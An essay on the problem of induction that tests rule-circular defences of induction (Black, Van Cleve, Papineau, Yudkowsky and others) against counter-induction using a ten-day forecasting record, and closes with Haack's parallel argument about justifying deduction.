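# Deductive and inductive justification, and whether induction can be ranked without circularity

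## Hume's argument and the test used for each proposal

The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies beliefs about things nobody has observed, when the only evidence comes from things people have observed. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen, and if pressed to defend this way of thinking, they will say that it has served them well. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) argued that this defence is circular. He made the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and rewrote it for *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

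Hume rarely used the word "induction", and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought that he had raised a problem about it. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the problem its modern standing in a 1926 address, in which he spoke of a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic. Bertrand Russell later wrote that if the problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". Some philosophers have since tried to justify induction by appealing to its track record, probability theory, simplicity or the aims of inquiry, and others have tried to do without it. Computer scientists face the same difficulty in machine learning theory, because an algorithm learns well only if it assumes something about its data in advance.

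### Deduction and induction

A deductive inference is one whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. An example is "All human beings are mortal; Madonna is a human being; so Madonna is mortal." If a premise is false, the conclusion may be false too, but nobody can accept the premises and reject the conclusion without contradiction. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in *The Problem of Induction* that deductive inferences preserve truth "by sacrificing any extension of content". The conclusion restates all or part of what the premises contain. It may still come as a surprise, as theorems of geometry can surprise people who have known the axioms for years.

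An inductive inference runs from observed cases to unobserved ones, and its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true. In Salmon's example, someone draws some of the balls from an urn, finds that every black one tastes of licorice, and concludes that all the black balls in the urn do. This conclusion covers balls that nobody has tasted, so it goes beyond the evidence and could be false. For instance, somebody may have dropped a tasteless black marble into the urn.

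The urn inference would become deductive if we added the premise that any two balls in the urn of the same colour also have the same flavour. The conclusion would then follow with certainty, but the new premise is also a claim about untasted balls, and the taster has no better grounds for it than for the original conclusion. Hume asked what could support a premise of this sort for nature as a whole.

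### The argument step by step

In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that if reason led us from the observed to the unobserved, it would rely on the principle that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". Philosophers now call this the uniformity principle, the claim that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume's argument about it, slightly shortened from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, goes as follows.

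1. Every argument is either demonstrative (reasoning from ideas alone) or probable (reasoning from experience).
2. Any inference from observed to unobserved cases presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only claims whose denial is a contradiction.
4. The denial of the uniformity principle is not a contradiction.
5. So no demonstrative argument establishes the uniformity principle.
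6. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes the uniformity principle.
7. No argument may presuppose its own conclusion.
8. So no probable argument establishes the uniformity principle.
9. So no argument establishes it, and no chain of reasoning leads from observed cases to unobserved ones.
10. An inference with no chain of reasoning behind it has no justification.
11. So inductive inferences have no justification.

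Hume argues that no demonstration can prove that nature will stay on its present course, because we can conceive of it changing. *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the section of the *Enquiry* that deals with induction, describes a body that falls from the clouds and resembles snow, except that it tastes of salt or feels like fire. Nobody has met such a thing, but the description is coherent, and so is "the sun will not rise tomorrow". By contrast, it is contradictory to deny that three times five is half of thirty. Pure reasoning can rule out only what is incoherent, so it cannot rule out a change in the course of nature.

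"Demonstrative" here is narrower than "deductive". A deductive argument can conclude that the uniformity principle is true if its premises are strong enough, but those premises would be claims about the world that need support themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore takes this half of the argument to exclude any a priori reasoning, meaning reasoning that makes no appeal to observation. The salty snow example, however, shows only that no a priori argument can make it certain that past patterns will continue. It leaves open whether one could make it probable, a possibility later philosophers have put a good deal of effort into exploring.

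The other half of Hume's argument concerns experience. The past uniformity of nature supports a prediction about tomorrow only if unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is the claim in dispute. Hume wrote in the *Enquiry* that anyone who tries to prove this claim from experience "must be evidently going in a circle".

Hume also considered the reply that bread nourishes because it has a hidden power to nourish, and that the effect must follow wherever the power is present. In the *Treatise* he granted this for the sake of argument and asked why the next loaf, which merely looks like the last one, should have the same power. If the answer is that things that look alike have had similar powers so far, he would ask why that should hold beyond the cases already seen, and so on "in infinitum".

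Critics have mostly attacked the second step, the claim that a single principle lies behind every inductive inference. The future resembles the past in some respects and not in others, and the uniformity principle does not specify which. For example, the fact that someone has been under forty on every birthday so far is no reason to expect them to be under forty on the next one. Some philosophers, including Elliott Sober, say that Hume wrongly inferred "there is one thing that all inductive inferences presuppose" from "each inductive inference presupposes something". John Norton has built on this criticism, arguing that different inductions rest on different facts. The criticism is fair, but Hume's argument can do without the principle, because it can be applied to a single inference, such as the one from earlier loaves of bread to the next. There is no contradiction in supposing that the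 next loaf will be poisonous, and arguing from earlier loaves that it won't be uses the very inference whose justification is in question.

Only the last two steps of the list mention justification, and scholars disagree about whether Hume held them. Millican writes in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction* that there is still no consensus even on what Hume was trying to prove. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that no process of reasoning produces our expectations. Hume's example of a child who avoids candles after burning a hand on a flame fits this reading well, because it is hard to believe that the child relied on an argument so obscure that philosophers cannot find it. Hume thought the expectation comes from custom, the mind's habit of passing from one thing to whatever has usually gone with it.

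The charge of circularity fits the psychological reading less well. People often form beliefs through bad arguments, so someone who only wanted to know what causes a belief would have little reason to care whether an argument begs the question. Loeb (2006) offers a middle reading, on which Hume assumed that induction is justified and denied that the justification has to come from an argument. Loeb may well be right about Hume, but his reading leaves open whether custom can justify anything. The first nine steps pose the same problem for a present-day defender of induction whichever reading is correct.

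### Stopping, looping and running on

Hume's difficulty is a special case of an older one. The ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, listed five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead to suspension of judgement. Three apply when someone keeps asking for a further reason. The chain of reasons can run on for ever, stop at something the speaker merely assumes, or loop back to an earlier claim. Philosophers call these three outcomes Agrippa's trilemma.

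Defenders of induction have faced all three problems: circular reasoning, an unproved stopping point and an infinite regress. Someone who trusts that nature is uniform because it has been uniform so far is reasoning in a circle. John Venn, the nineteenth-century logician, held that logic cannot prove the uniformity of nature and must take it as a postulate. In 1670, well before Hume, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote that if the principles supporting induction themselves came from induction, they would need further principles, and so on to infinity. He stopped the regress at principles he credited to reason. The problem with stopping is that anyone can do so at any principle. Someone could postulate that nature is about to change, just as Venn postulated that it is uniform.

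The philosopher Richard Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of circular argument in 1953. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises. The premise may go unnoticed. Salmon points out that for some two thousand years, mathematicians offered proofs of Euclid's fifth postulate, about parallel lines, that unknowingly assumed an equivalent proposition. An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. An example is "Most inferences by this rule have turned out well, so most inferences by this rule turn out well", when "this rule" is the rule used to draw the conclusion. The reasoner follows the rule without assuming as a premise that it is reliable.

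Philosophers generally agree that premise-circular arguments prove nothing. Some defend rule-circular ones, arguing that a rule that is in fact reliable can yield justified beliefs, even about itself. Salmon's story of the crystal gazer illustrates the worry that an unreliable method could be defended in the same way. A scientist asks the gazer whether crystal gazing is a good way to predict the future. He consults his ball and says that it will work very well. When the scientist objects that its record is poor, the gazer replies that scientists use their own method to judge their own method, so he may do the same. He adds that, according to the ball, scientific predictions will soon do badly.

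William Alston, an American epistemologist, made this point about sources of belief such as sense perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he held that if perception is reliable, we can use its record to show that it is, although we have to use perception to check the record. He then observed that if gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, its record can support it in the same way. Because this argument is open to every source, it cannot help us tell the sources that deserve trust from the ones that do not.

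### The ten-day record

A small example makes the comparison definite. Suppose that some event either happens on a given day, which we write as 1, or fails to happen, which we write as 0. Over ten days the record is

1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1

and the task is to predict day eleven. Three forecasters have been at work since the start. The majority forecaster predicts whichever outcome has been commoner so far. The minority forecaster predicts whichever has been rarer, and so follows counter-induction, the rule that what has happened most often so far will happen less often from now on. The even forecaster pays no attention to the record and gives each outcome probability 1/2 every day.

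There is no record on day one, so we assume the majority forecaster predicts 1 and the minority forecaster predicts 0. From day two, 1 is always the more common outcome so far. The majority forecaster therefore predicts 1 every day and is wrong only on day five, while the minority forecaster predicts 0 every day and is right only on day five.

| Forecaster | Days right out of ten | Forecast for day eleven |
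|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9 | 1 |
| Minority | 1 | 0 |
| Even | never picks an outcome | probability 1/2 for each |

The opening guesses hardly matter. Had the two forecasters swapped them, the scores would have been 8 and 2.

The majority forecaster could have lost on a different record. Suppose the record is 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1, and each forecaster repeats its opening guess whenever the counts are level. The majority forecaster predicts 1 and the result is 0, then predicts 0 and the result is 1. The counts are now level, so it returns to 1, and the cycle repeats until it has all ten predictions wrong. The minority forecaster gets all ten right. A cleverer inductive method would detect the alternation, but one can construct a record that defeats that method too. This illustrates Hume's point about salty snow: a world where the sensible-looking rule does badly involves no contradiction.

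### Three questions about induction

The record also helps separate three questions that people often confuse: whether induction works, why it works, and what entitles us to rely on it.

Whether induction works is partly a question about its past record. The majority forecaster has been right on nine days out of ten, and Hume never disputed facts of this kind. He wrote, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference. To say that induction works is also to make a claim about day eleven, which the record doesn't support without a further inference.

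Induction might work because a stable mechanism produces the outcomes, something like a coin heavily weighted towards 1. That would explain the ten days very well, but so would a mechanism that behaves like the weighted coin for ten days and then changes. Some philosophers reply that a law with a built-in time limit is a worse explanation than a law without one. They may be right, but they then need a reason to think that better explanations are more likely to be true of days nobody has seen. Describing how the human mind forms expectations doesn't justify induction either. Russell imagined a person whose mental habits do not follow the inductive pattern. If the only support for induction is that most minds work that way, we can object only that this person's mind is different.

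The remaining question is whether we are entitled to rely on induction. P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1952 that the meaning of "reasonable" removes this question. On his account, being reasonable about matters of fact means proportioning one's belief to the evidence, and a large number of favourable instances in varied circumstances is by definition good evidence for a generalisation. Asking whether induction in general is reasonable is then like asking whether the law of the land is legal. Strawson treated whether induction will continue to succeed as a separate question of fact.

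Salmon's (1957) reply in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* seems to me hard to answer. If Strawson is right, our basic standards are a convention. Someone with different standards would think our best-supported conclusions were refuted, and neither side could show that the other's standards were worse for finding out the facts. The minority forecaster is as entitled to say "by my standards, 0 is the reasonable prediction" as the majority forecaster is to say the opposite.

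### Ranking one method above another

Disputes about justification also go wrong when people lose track of what they are trying to justify. Justifying a single belief, such as the belief that the next black ball will taste of licorice, is usually easy because the taster can point to the sample and to the accepted principle that observed instances support a generalisation. When the principle itself needs justifying, the taster has no further accepted principle to point to. Herbert Feigl, a philosopher of science, used separate words for the two tasks. Validating an inference or a rule means showing that it follows from rules already accepted, while vindicating a rule means showing that it suits a purpose, such as making correct predictions. As Salmon observed, Strawson's argument shows at most that nobody can validate induction as a whole, so it doesn't rule out vindicating it.

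Salmon also stated the problem as a comparison. There are many possible rules for inferring unobserved cases from observed ones, including rules that treat the past as irrelevant, and the problem is to justify a choice among them. A ranking orders beliefs, or methods for forming them, by how much they deserve trust. It requires less than a proof of reliability, since one method can deserve more trust than another even if neither is guaranteed to work. But it also requires a reason to prefer one method to another, so an argument that supports induction and counter-induction equally well does not rank induction higher, even if the argument is sound.

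Two questions therefore bear on any proposal for justifying induction, or for replacing it:

- Does the proposal rank the majority forecaster above the minority forecaster for day eleven?
- Does any premise of the proposal already favour the majority forecaster?

The simplest argument for a ranking is that the majority forecaster has been right nine times out of ten, so it deserves more trust tomorrow. This argument does rank the forecasters, but it assumes that past success is a guide to a day outside the record. Someone who doubts that ten days of outcomes are any guide to day eleven will also doubt that ten days of scores are. Hume's observation that either outcome is conceivable does not favour any forecaster in advance, but it also gives no reason to rank one above another.

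Proposals can differ in how strong their premises are. The uniformity principle is enough by itself to guarantee that the majority forecaster wins, while a much weaker assumption might only give it an advantage. A proposal that needs only the weaker assumption has made progress, even if it still assumes something. Comparing a proposal with the even forecaster is a useful check. Hume gave no reason to expect the reverse of the past, so a person persuaded by his argument has no more reason to side with the minority forecaster than with the majority one, and would more naturally stay at 1/2. A proposal could defeat counter-induction and still give that person no reason to move from 1/2.

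## Judging induction by its own record

The argument from the majority forecaster's nine successes depends on past success being a guide to day eleven, which is what is in doubt. Several philosophers have accepted this point and still defended the argument. They hold that a person may use induction to assess induction, and that the circularity is harmless.

### Black's self-supporting argument

In 1958 the Cornell philosopher Max Black wrote the argument out in a form that keeps the rule apart from the premises. His rule lets a person argue from "most of the A's examined so far, in varied conditions, have been B" to "probably the next A will be B". Black then took the A's to be uses of this very rule, and counted a use as successful if it led from true premises to a true conclusion. The argument becomes:

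- Premise: most uses of the rule so far, in varied conditions, have been successful.
- Conclusion: probably the next use of the rule will be successful.

Anyone can check the premise by comparing past predictions with what happened. The premise does not include the claim that the rule is reliable or that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, so the argument is rule-circular, not premise-circular. As Salmon explains in Black's defence, every inference has to follow some rule, and nobody could infer anything if each rule first had to be stated as a premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on induction, James Van Cleve (1984) and David Papineau (1992) later used arguments of the same kind.

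People often judge particular inductive methods by their records, as they judge thermometers and witnesses, and nobody thinks this improper. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, gives the example of "persistence forecasting", which predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. A meteorologist told him that it still compared well with more sophisticated techniques. Lipton argues that "induction is reliable" is the same sort of factual claim, about a correlation between what people infer and what turns out to be the case. It would be strange if the usual kind of evidence could support every such claim except this one.

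Unlike someone checking a thermometer, someone checking induction has to use the very thing being checked to decide what the check shows. Lipton admits that calling this rule-circularity does not make it harmless. Using a doubtful rule could be just as bad as assuming a doubtful premise.

### Van Cleve's externalism

Van Cleve, an American epistemologist, tried to show why it is not as bad. His defence depends on externalism, the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer doesn't know. On the best-known version, reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. A child with good eyesight can know there is a dog in the garden without having any opinion about whether eyesight is reliable.

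For a person who follows the majority rule, the defence goes like this:

1. The person has compared ten forecasts with ten outcomes, and so has a justified belief that the rule succeeded nine times.
2. The rule is in fact reliable, although nobody has shown that it is.
3. A reliable rule leads from justified premises to justified conclusions.
4. By the majority rule, nine successes in ten support the conclusion that the rule will mostly succeed.
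5. So the person's belief in that conclusion is justified.

Step 2 has to be true, but nobody has to know it, so a person could start with an unsupported belief that induction is reliable and end up with knowledge. The argument "P, therefore P" could never do that, because anyone who used it would already need a reliable belief in P.

Anyone who finds this too convenient needs to propose another requirement, and the natural one is that we must know a source of belief is reliable before it can give us knowledge. Under that requirement, nobody could know anything. We would have to learn that the source is reliable from another source, which we would first have to know is reliable too, and since we have only a few sources, we would soon return to one we had already used. Van Cleve argued in 2003 that externalism is the only alternative to scepticism, and this regress gives his claim real support.

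The problem is step 2. A person who follows the minority rule can write out the same five steps, replacing "majority" with "minority" and "nine successes" with "one success". If the minority rule is reliable from now on, that person is the one whose belief is justified. Externalism therefore allows one forecaster to deserve more trust than the other, but which one depends on what happens next, and neither can find that out by examining the argument. Van Cleve explains how the majority forecaster could deserve more trust but gives no reason to think that it does.

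### Salmon's objection on the ten-day record

Salmon made the parallel exact by stating the reverse of Black's rule, under which one can argue from "most of the A's examined so far have not been B" to "probably the next A will be B". If most of the Italians someone has met have dark eyes, they would expect the next Italian to have dark eyes under Black's rule and light eyes under the reverse rule. Salmon then applied the reverse rule to its own history. Under that rule, the fact that it has usually failed means that it will probably succeed next time.

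The ten-day record shows how this works. Write S for a forecast that succeeded and F for one that failed. The majority forecaster's score sheet is

S S S S F S S S S S

and the minority forecaster's is

F F F F S F F F F F

On the majority forecaster's sheet, S is the commoner entry. The majority rule predicts the commoner entry, so it predicts another S. On the minority forecaster's sheet, S is the rarer entry. The minority rule predicts the rarer entry, so it also predicts an S. Each rule, applied to its own sheet, leads to the conclusion that the next forecast made by that rule will be right. They cannot both be right, because one forecasts 1 for day eleven and the other forecasts 0. Either rule can also judge the other's sheet:

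| Rule used to judge | Majority forecast for day eleven | Minority forecast for day eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | will be right | will be wrong |
| Minority rule | will be wrong | will be right |

The two sides agree on all the past facts, including the ten outcomes and the two score sheets, and disagree only about what to infer from them.

The majority forecaster predicted 1 every day, so it succeeded on exactly the days when the outcome was 1, and its score sheet repeats the original record in different symbols. Asking whether the majority rule will succeed on day eleven is therefore the same as asking whether the outcome will be 1. The real record of induction covers many subjects, from tides to medicines, so it contains far more data than any single series, but extending it to new cases still takes the same kind of inductive step.

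A rule can fail this test. On the alternating record 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1, the majority forecaster got all ten days wrong, and the majority rule applied to those ten failures predicts an eleventh. A person who followed the rule would have to forecast 1 for day eleven and also expect that forecast to fail. The minority forecaster got all ten days right, but the minority rule applied to those ten successes predicts a failure, so a person who followed it would also have to expect their next forecast to fail.

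The two rules always disagree, so one succeeds whenever the other fails. The majority rule predicts its own success if it has been right more than half the time. The minority rule predicts its own success if it has been right less than half the time, which is the same condition. Leaving ties aside, the two rules therefore pass or fail together on every possible record, and further evidence could not make this test favour either one.

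Black replied that he accepted self-support only for rules that we have no independent reason to reject, and he thought we could show counter-induction to be self-defeating. Suppose the outcome is 0 on each of the next nine days and the minority forecaster gets every one of them right. Its score is now ten out of nineteen, so by its own rule it should expect to fail. A person who followed the rule would trust it as long as it kept failing and stop trusting it once it began to work. This looks absurd only to someone who thinks that a rule with a good record deserves more trust than a rule with a bad one, which the follower of the minority rule denies.

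The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a related defence, that a way of reasoning is "innocent until proven guilty". Justification has to start somewhere, and it can only start from the rules we already use. On this view induction needs no defence until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it, while counter-induction is no longer presumed innocent because it has usually led to false conclusions. This presumption is a sensible policy for people who already reason inductively. But the case against counter-induction rests on its past failures, which are a reason not to use it in future only if we accept the majority rule.

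Black claimed less than some of his successors. He acknowledged that anyone who rejects all inductive arguments will also reject self-supporting ones. But he held that inductive support comes in degrees. If we already have some reason to trust a rule, using it may show that it is much better than we thought, or worse. Salmon was willing to return to this idea once someone had supplied the initial reason, but he did not think Black had. The encyclopedia article *Induction*, which defends self-supporting arguments against the charge of circularity, also concedes that they do "not go to the roots of the philosophical perplexity".

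### Papineau's consistency check

Papineau, a British philosopher, replied to Salmon's kind of objection that he never meant the argument to persuade a sceptic. He meant it for people who already make inductions, who can use it to check that their practice is consistent, in the sense that induction looks reliable by their own standards. Induction passes this check, but it could have failed, and anyone who found by induction that induction usually fails would have a serious problem.

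Lipton takes a similar view. He points out that an argument can be useless against someone who rejects its method, just as a proof is useless against someone who refuses to reason, and still be useful to someone who accepts the method. I think both are right, and the check is worth making because it would expose a rule such as "never trust a general rule", which anyone who followed it would have to distrust.

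However, if the argument only checks consistency, it cannot rank induction above other consistent methods, which on the ten-day record include counter-induction and even forecasting. An even forecaster, who gives each outcome probability 1/2, will also give probability 1/2 to the success of each rival's forecast for day eleven, which is consistent. Papineau's argument can reassure the majority forecaster, but it gives the even forecaster no reason to change these probabilities.

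### A program that inspects its own reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, reached a related position in 2008 while trying to work out how to build an AI that could rewrite its own source code. To decide whether to replace the part of itself that performs induction, such a program has to predict how well the old and new versions would do, and so it has to learn from how each has done on past problems. Yudkowsky sees no reason for it to stop using induction while it evaluates induction, because it would then be making its most important decision without its best tool. He appeals to the physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle that one should always use all the information one has.

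Yudkowsky argues that nobody would want the program to delete its capacity for induction, so a philosophy on which induction is unjustifiable must have gone wrong. But this shows only that the designers prefer induction, and they prefer it because they expect it to keep working. A program built on the minority rule would examine its one success in ten and decide to leave its code as it was. Yudkowsky admits that such minds are possible, and that they would give their methods' past failures as the reason to keep using them.

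The example does show that self-examination can change the examiner, a possibility the word "circular" hides. A program that follows the majority rule could use the alternating record to compare its rule with a rival, "predict the opposite of yesterday's outcome". The majority rule has failed every time, while the rival has been right every day since day two. The program would judge by past success, the standard it started with, and adopt the rival. Yudkowsky expects people who inspect their foundations to improve them in this way, and he has little patience for doubt undertaken only out of duty.

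Yudkowsky expects the future to resemble the past because that rule has usually worked. A simple and regular universe would explain why it works, and natural selection would explain how brains came to use it, since brains that expected the reverse of the past would soon have died out. He accepts that this physics and biology rest on induction, and that his explanation therefore loops back to it, but he denies that he is arguing in a circle. He contrasts his case with a sheet of paper that says that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Anyone who trusted the sheet would be claiming to know the mass of helium without examining any. Nothing connects the ink to the atoms, so it would be a miracle if the figure were right. Eyes and brains, by contrast, have a causal history that could explain why they get things right.

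### Using a rule and citing one's trust in it

Yudkowsky also proposed a test for beliefs in general. A person should be able to support each belief with a specific argument in some framework of reasoning, and should never have to say "I believe because I believe". He drew this contrast partly from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

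Someone who uses the majority rule to assess the rule itself infers from nine successful forecasts in ten days that the next will probably succeed. If only one of the ten had succeeded, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Someone who argues only that the next forecast will succeed because the majority rule is trustworthy would have had no reason to change their view.

Religious believers sometimes say that a scripture is the word of God because the scripture says so. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to test a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the point to a guru who vouches for himself. The difference between using and citing does not quite rule out such cases. A believer can adopt the rule "accept whatever this book states", find in the book the sentence "this book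 is reliable", and apply the rule to conclude that the book is reliable. The believer has used a rule on a specific piece of evidence, just as the majority forecaster did.

The believer's argument fails because it would have reached the same conclusion even if the book were full of errors. Lipton calls this self-certification. He suggests that in a good inductive inference, a person would not have drawn the conclusion had it been false. A doctor can infer measles from Koplik spots, small spots that come with the disease, because a patient without measles would not have them. But an unreliable book could easily contain a claim that it is reliable, so the claim is not evidence of its reliability.

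A believer could make a better case for trusting the book by checking its other statements. Yudkowsky says that if the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and had been right about everything else people could check, he would take its account of its own origin seriously. The support would then come from the checks. Errors elsewhere in a book also cast doubt on its claim to be reliable.

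Lipton's standard usefully separates a checked record from an unchecked boast, but it doesn't separate the majority rule from the minority rule. The inference from nine successes to a tenth is good if a stable mechanism produced the outcomes, and bad if the mechanism was going to change after day ten. Lipton accepts that his standard depends on such facts. He says that if Hume was right that nothing ties one event to another, the argument from induction's record is worthless, as is every other inductive argument.

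### Is self-endorsement too cheap?

Jonathan Vogel argued against reliabilism in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows without knowing whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she notes that the two agree. After many such readings, she infers by induction that the gauge is reliable. If it is, then every step she took was reliable too, and reliabilism implies that she now knows the gauge is reliable. But she has never looked inside the tank, and a gauge stuck at "full" would have given her the same record of agreement. Vogel called this bootstrapping and concluded that any theory that permits it must be wrong.

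Induction's record can rest on independent checks, which Roxanne's lacked. The majority forecaster lost a point on day five because somebody looked at what happened that day. Had the forecaster counted each forecast as correct because a trusted rule had produced it, the score would have been ten out of ten regardless of what happened. Vogel's objection therefore doesn't apply to past predictions that people have checked against observation. We rely on induction only when we use the score to predict how the forecaster will do on day eleven.

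The problem goes deeper for sense perception, because we also have to use perception to establish its record. In his original 1986 paper on the subject, Alston argued that such a record can still justify a belief that the senses are reliable. If it looks to me as though there is a goldfinch outside the window and I have no reason for doubt, I may be justified in believing that one is there without first justifying my trust in my eyes. I can then collect many such beliefs and infer from their success that my senses are reliable. This argument could never convince someone who really doubted the senses, because they would reject its premises. But it could give someone who already relies on the senses in practice reasons to believe that they are reliable.

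Alston later called this result "a stone instead of bread", because the crystal gazer can claim as much. Richard Fumerton, an American epistemologist, went further and rejected externalism because it lets people use induction to justify induction. I find Alston's complaint more damaging. Fumerton relies on the intuition that such arguments are pathetic, and Van Cleve can answer that the alternative is to know nothing. Alston grants that the arguments may succeed, but observes that even then they don't help us decide which sources to trust.

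Coherence does not help either, and Yudkowsky himself warns against treating it as a mark of truth. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will five copies of an invented map. Self-examination can still reveal some faulty methods. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman pointed out that if eyesight went wrong at random, people would notice because many of their beliefs would conflict. A perfectly systematic error produces no such conflicts. The minority and majority rules differ in a perfectly systematic way, so neither can fail a test that the other would pass.

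### Bartley's openness to criticism

The American philosopher William Warren Bartley, a student of Karl Popper, thought it was a mistake to demand justification at all. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), he responded to religious writers who had argued that rationalists cannot justify their trust in reason without relying on reason, so they too rest on a commitment and have no right to criticise anyone else's. Bartley replied that a rationalist does not need a commitment. On his view, later known as pancritical rationalism, a rational person holds every belief open to criticism, including this view itself, and does not claim to have justified any of them.

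Yudkowsky and Bartley both hold that no belief is exempt from examination, but only Yudkowsky still demands a justification for everything, even though he expects some justifications to loop. Bartley avoids the charge of circularity because he offers no argument that induction is reliable. The British philosopher John Watkins objected that Bartley's position is too safe, because if a critic finds a fault in it, its defender can reply that this proves how open to criticism it is. The objection has some force, but Bartley could meet it by saying which criticisms would make him give up the position.

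Openness to criticism rules out the believer who will let nothing count against the book, but it helps less with the forecasters. The obvious criticism of the minority forecaster is that it has been wrong nine times out of ten. A follower of the minority rule can consider this with an open mind, agree, and take it as encouragement. The criticism has force only if both sides accept that past failure counts against a method.

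### Which defences amount to "I believe because I believe"

The phrase fairly describes some defences of induction. It fits anyone who holds that nature will stay uniform because it is uniform, and anyone who compiles a record of success without checking the predictions, as Roxanne did with her gauge. It also fits the presumption of innocence if the only argument offered for our rules is that they are ours.

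Black, Van Cleve, Papineau and Yudkowsky support their trust in induction with its observed successes. If induction had failed instead, their own rule would have led them to distrust it, so they are doing more than repeating a belief when they infer that it will keep working. Hume's charge of circularity is still correct about the inference from past successes to future ones.

The follower of the minority rule is also saying more than "I believe because I believe". That person can cite nine observed failures, apply a definite rule to them and conclude that the rule will succeed on day eleven. So a defender of induction can refute the accusation of merely saying "I believe because I believe" and still have no reason to rank the majority forecaster first. The premises of the argument from the record favour neither forecaster, and the preference for 1 comes entirely from the rule the majority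 forecaster uses to interpret them.

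## Whether deduction can justify itself

A defender of induction may reply that the demand for a non-circular justification is unfair. Nobody demands a proof that deduction is reliable, and any such proof would have to use deduction. On this view, the circularity Hume found affects all reasoning, so induction is no worse off than deductive reasoning, such as that used in geometry.

### The Tortoise's notebook

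Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined someone making this demand of deduction. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down part of a proof from Euclid, which in slightly simpler words runs:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet C, the statement "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and he challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, and he does. Achilles then says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this is a further conditional, "if A, B and C are true, Z must be true", and that he could accept A, B and C and still doubt it. Achilles writes it in his notebook as D. The Tortoise grants D but still doesn't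 accept Z, so Achilles has to add E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook holds a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

The Tortoise will accept any premise, but he never draws a conclusion. To get from premises to a conclusion, a reasoner has to follow a rule, and writing the rule down as another premise only makes the list of premises longer. Achilles went wrong when he asked the Tortoise to accept C, the premise that if A and B are true, Z must be true. If Z already follows from A and B, C adds nothing, and if Z doesn't follow, C is false.

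The story supports Salmon's point in defence of Black, that nobody can turn every rule into a premise before using it. So the majority forecaster is not specially at fault for following a rule it has not first established. But the story does not help us choose a rule, because the Tortoise proposes no rival. He resembles the even forecaster, which looks at the record and leaves its forecast unchanged.

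### Haack's parallel

In *The Justification of Deduction* (1976), Susan Haack argued that the problems with justifying induction also arise for deduction. An inductive defence of deduction would be too weak, because it would show at most that deductive inferences usually preserve truth, and a deductive defence would be circular.

Her example is modus ponens, the rule for inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Logicians usually defend it with a truth table, on which "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Varzi's *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of Haack's book of that name, sets out the defence as follows.

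1. Suppose that "A" and "if A then B" are true.
2. By the truth table, if "A" and "if A then B" are true, then "B" is true.
3. So "B" is true.

The step to the last line is itself a use of modus ponens. Haack's objection is that this kind of defence works just as well for a bad rule. She described a rule she named modus morons, which goes from "B" and "if A then B" to "A". By this rule, someone who knows that the street gets wet if it rains, and sees that the street is wet, may conclude that it has rained, even if a burst pipe is the cause. The defence goes:

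1. Suppose that "B" and "if A then B" are true.
2. Then this much holds: if "B" is true, "if A then B" is true. Call this Q.
3. By the truth table, if "A" is true, then Q holds.
4. So "A" is true.

The last step is invalid because it uses modus morons to infer "'A' is true" from Q and "if 'A' is true, then Q". But a critic who rejects the defence for that reason has already assumed that modus morons is a bad rule. Modus ponens and modus morons are in much the same position as the majority and minority rules were when each was used to evaluate its own score sheet.

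The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett thought that a defence of induction has to persuade people who doubt it, whereas a defence of deduction only has to explain why it works to people who already accept it, which a circular argument can do. Haack answered that general acceptance is not enough, because otherwise any belief that everyone held would be justified. If deduction does need a persuasive defence, a circular one won't do, since the invalid rule modus morons can be defended in the same way.

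### Where the bad rule fails

However, the ten-day record is enough to show that modus morons is invalid. Let A be "the outcome on day five was 1" and B be "the outcome on day four was 1". B is true, so by the truth table "if A then B" is also true. Modus morons then yields A, but the outcome on day five was 0, so anyone who accepts the record and follows the rule will contradict the record.

The minority forecaster faces no such contradiction, because its prediction of 0 for day eleven is consistent with every fact about the first ten days. Its nine failures show that it has not always worked, but the rule does not imply that it has. A deductive rule is supposed to preserve truth in every case, including those already observed, so one observed failure refutes it, whereas an inductive rule makes a claim about cases nobody has seen. The critic who points out the contradiction is still using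 deduction, as Haack would insist, so this does not justify deduction without presupposing it, but it does show that deduction has a way of eliminating bad rules that induction lacks.

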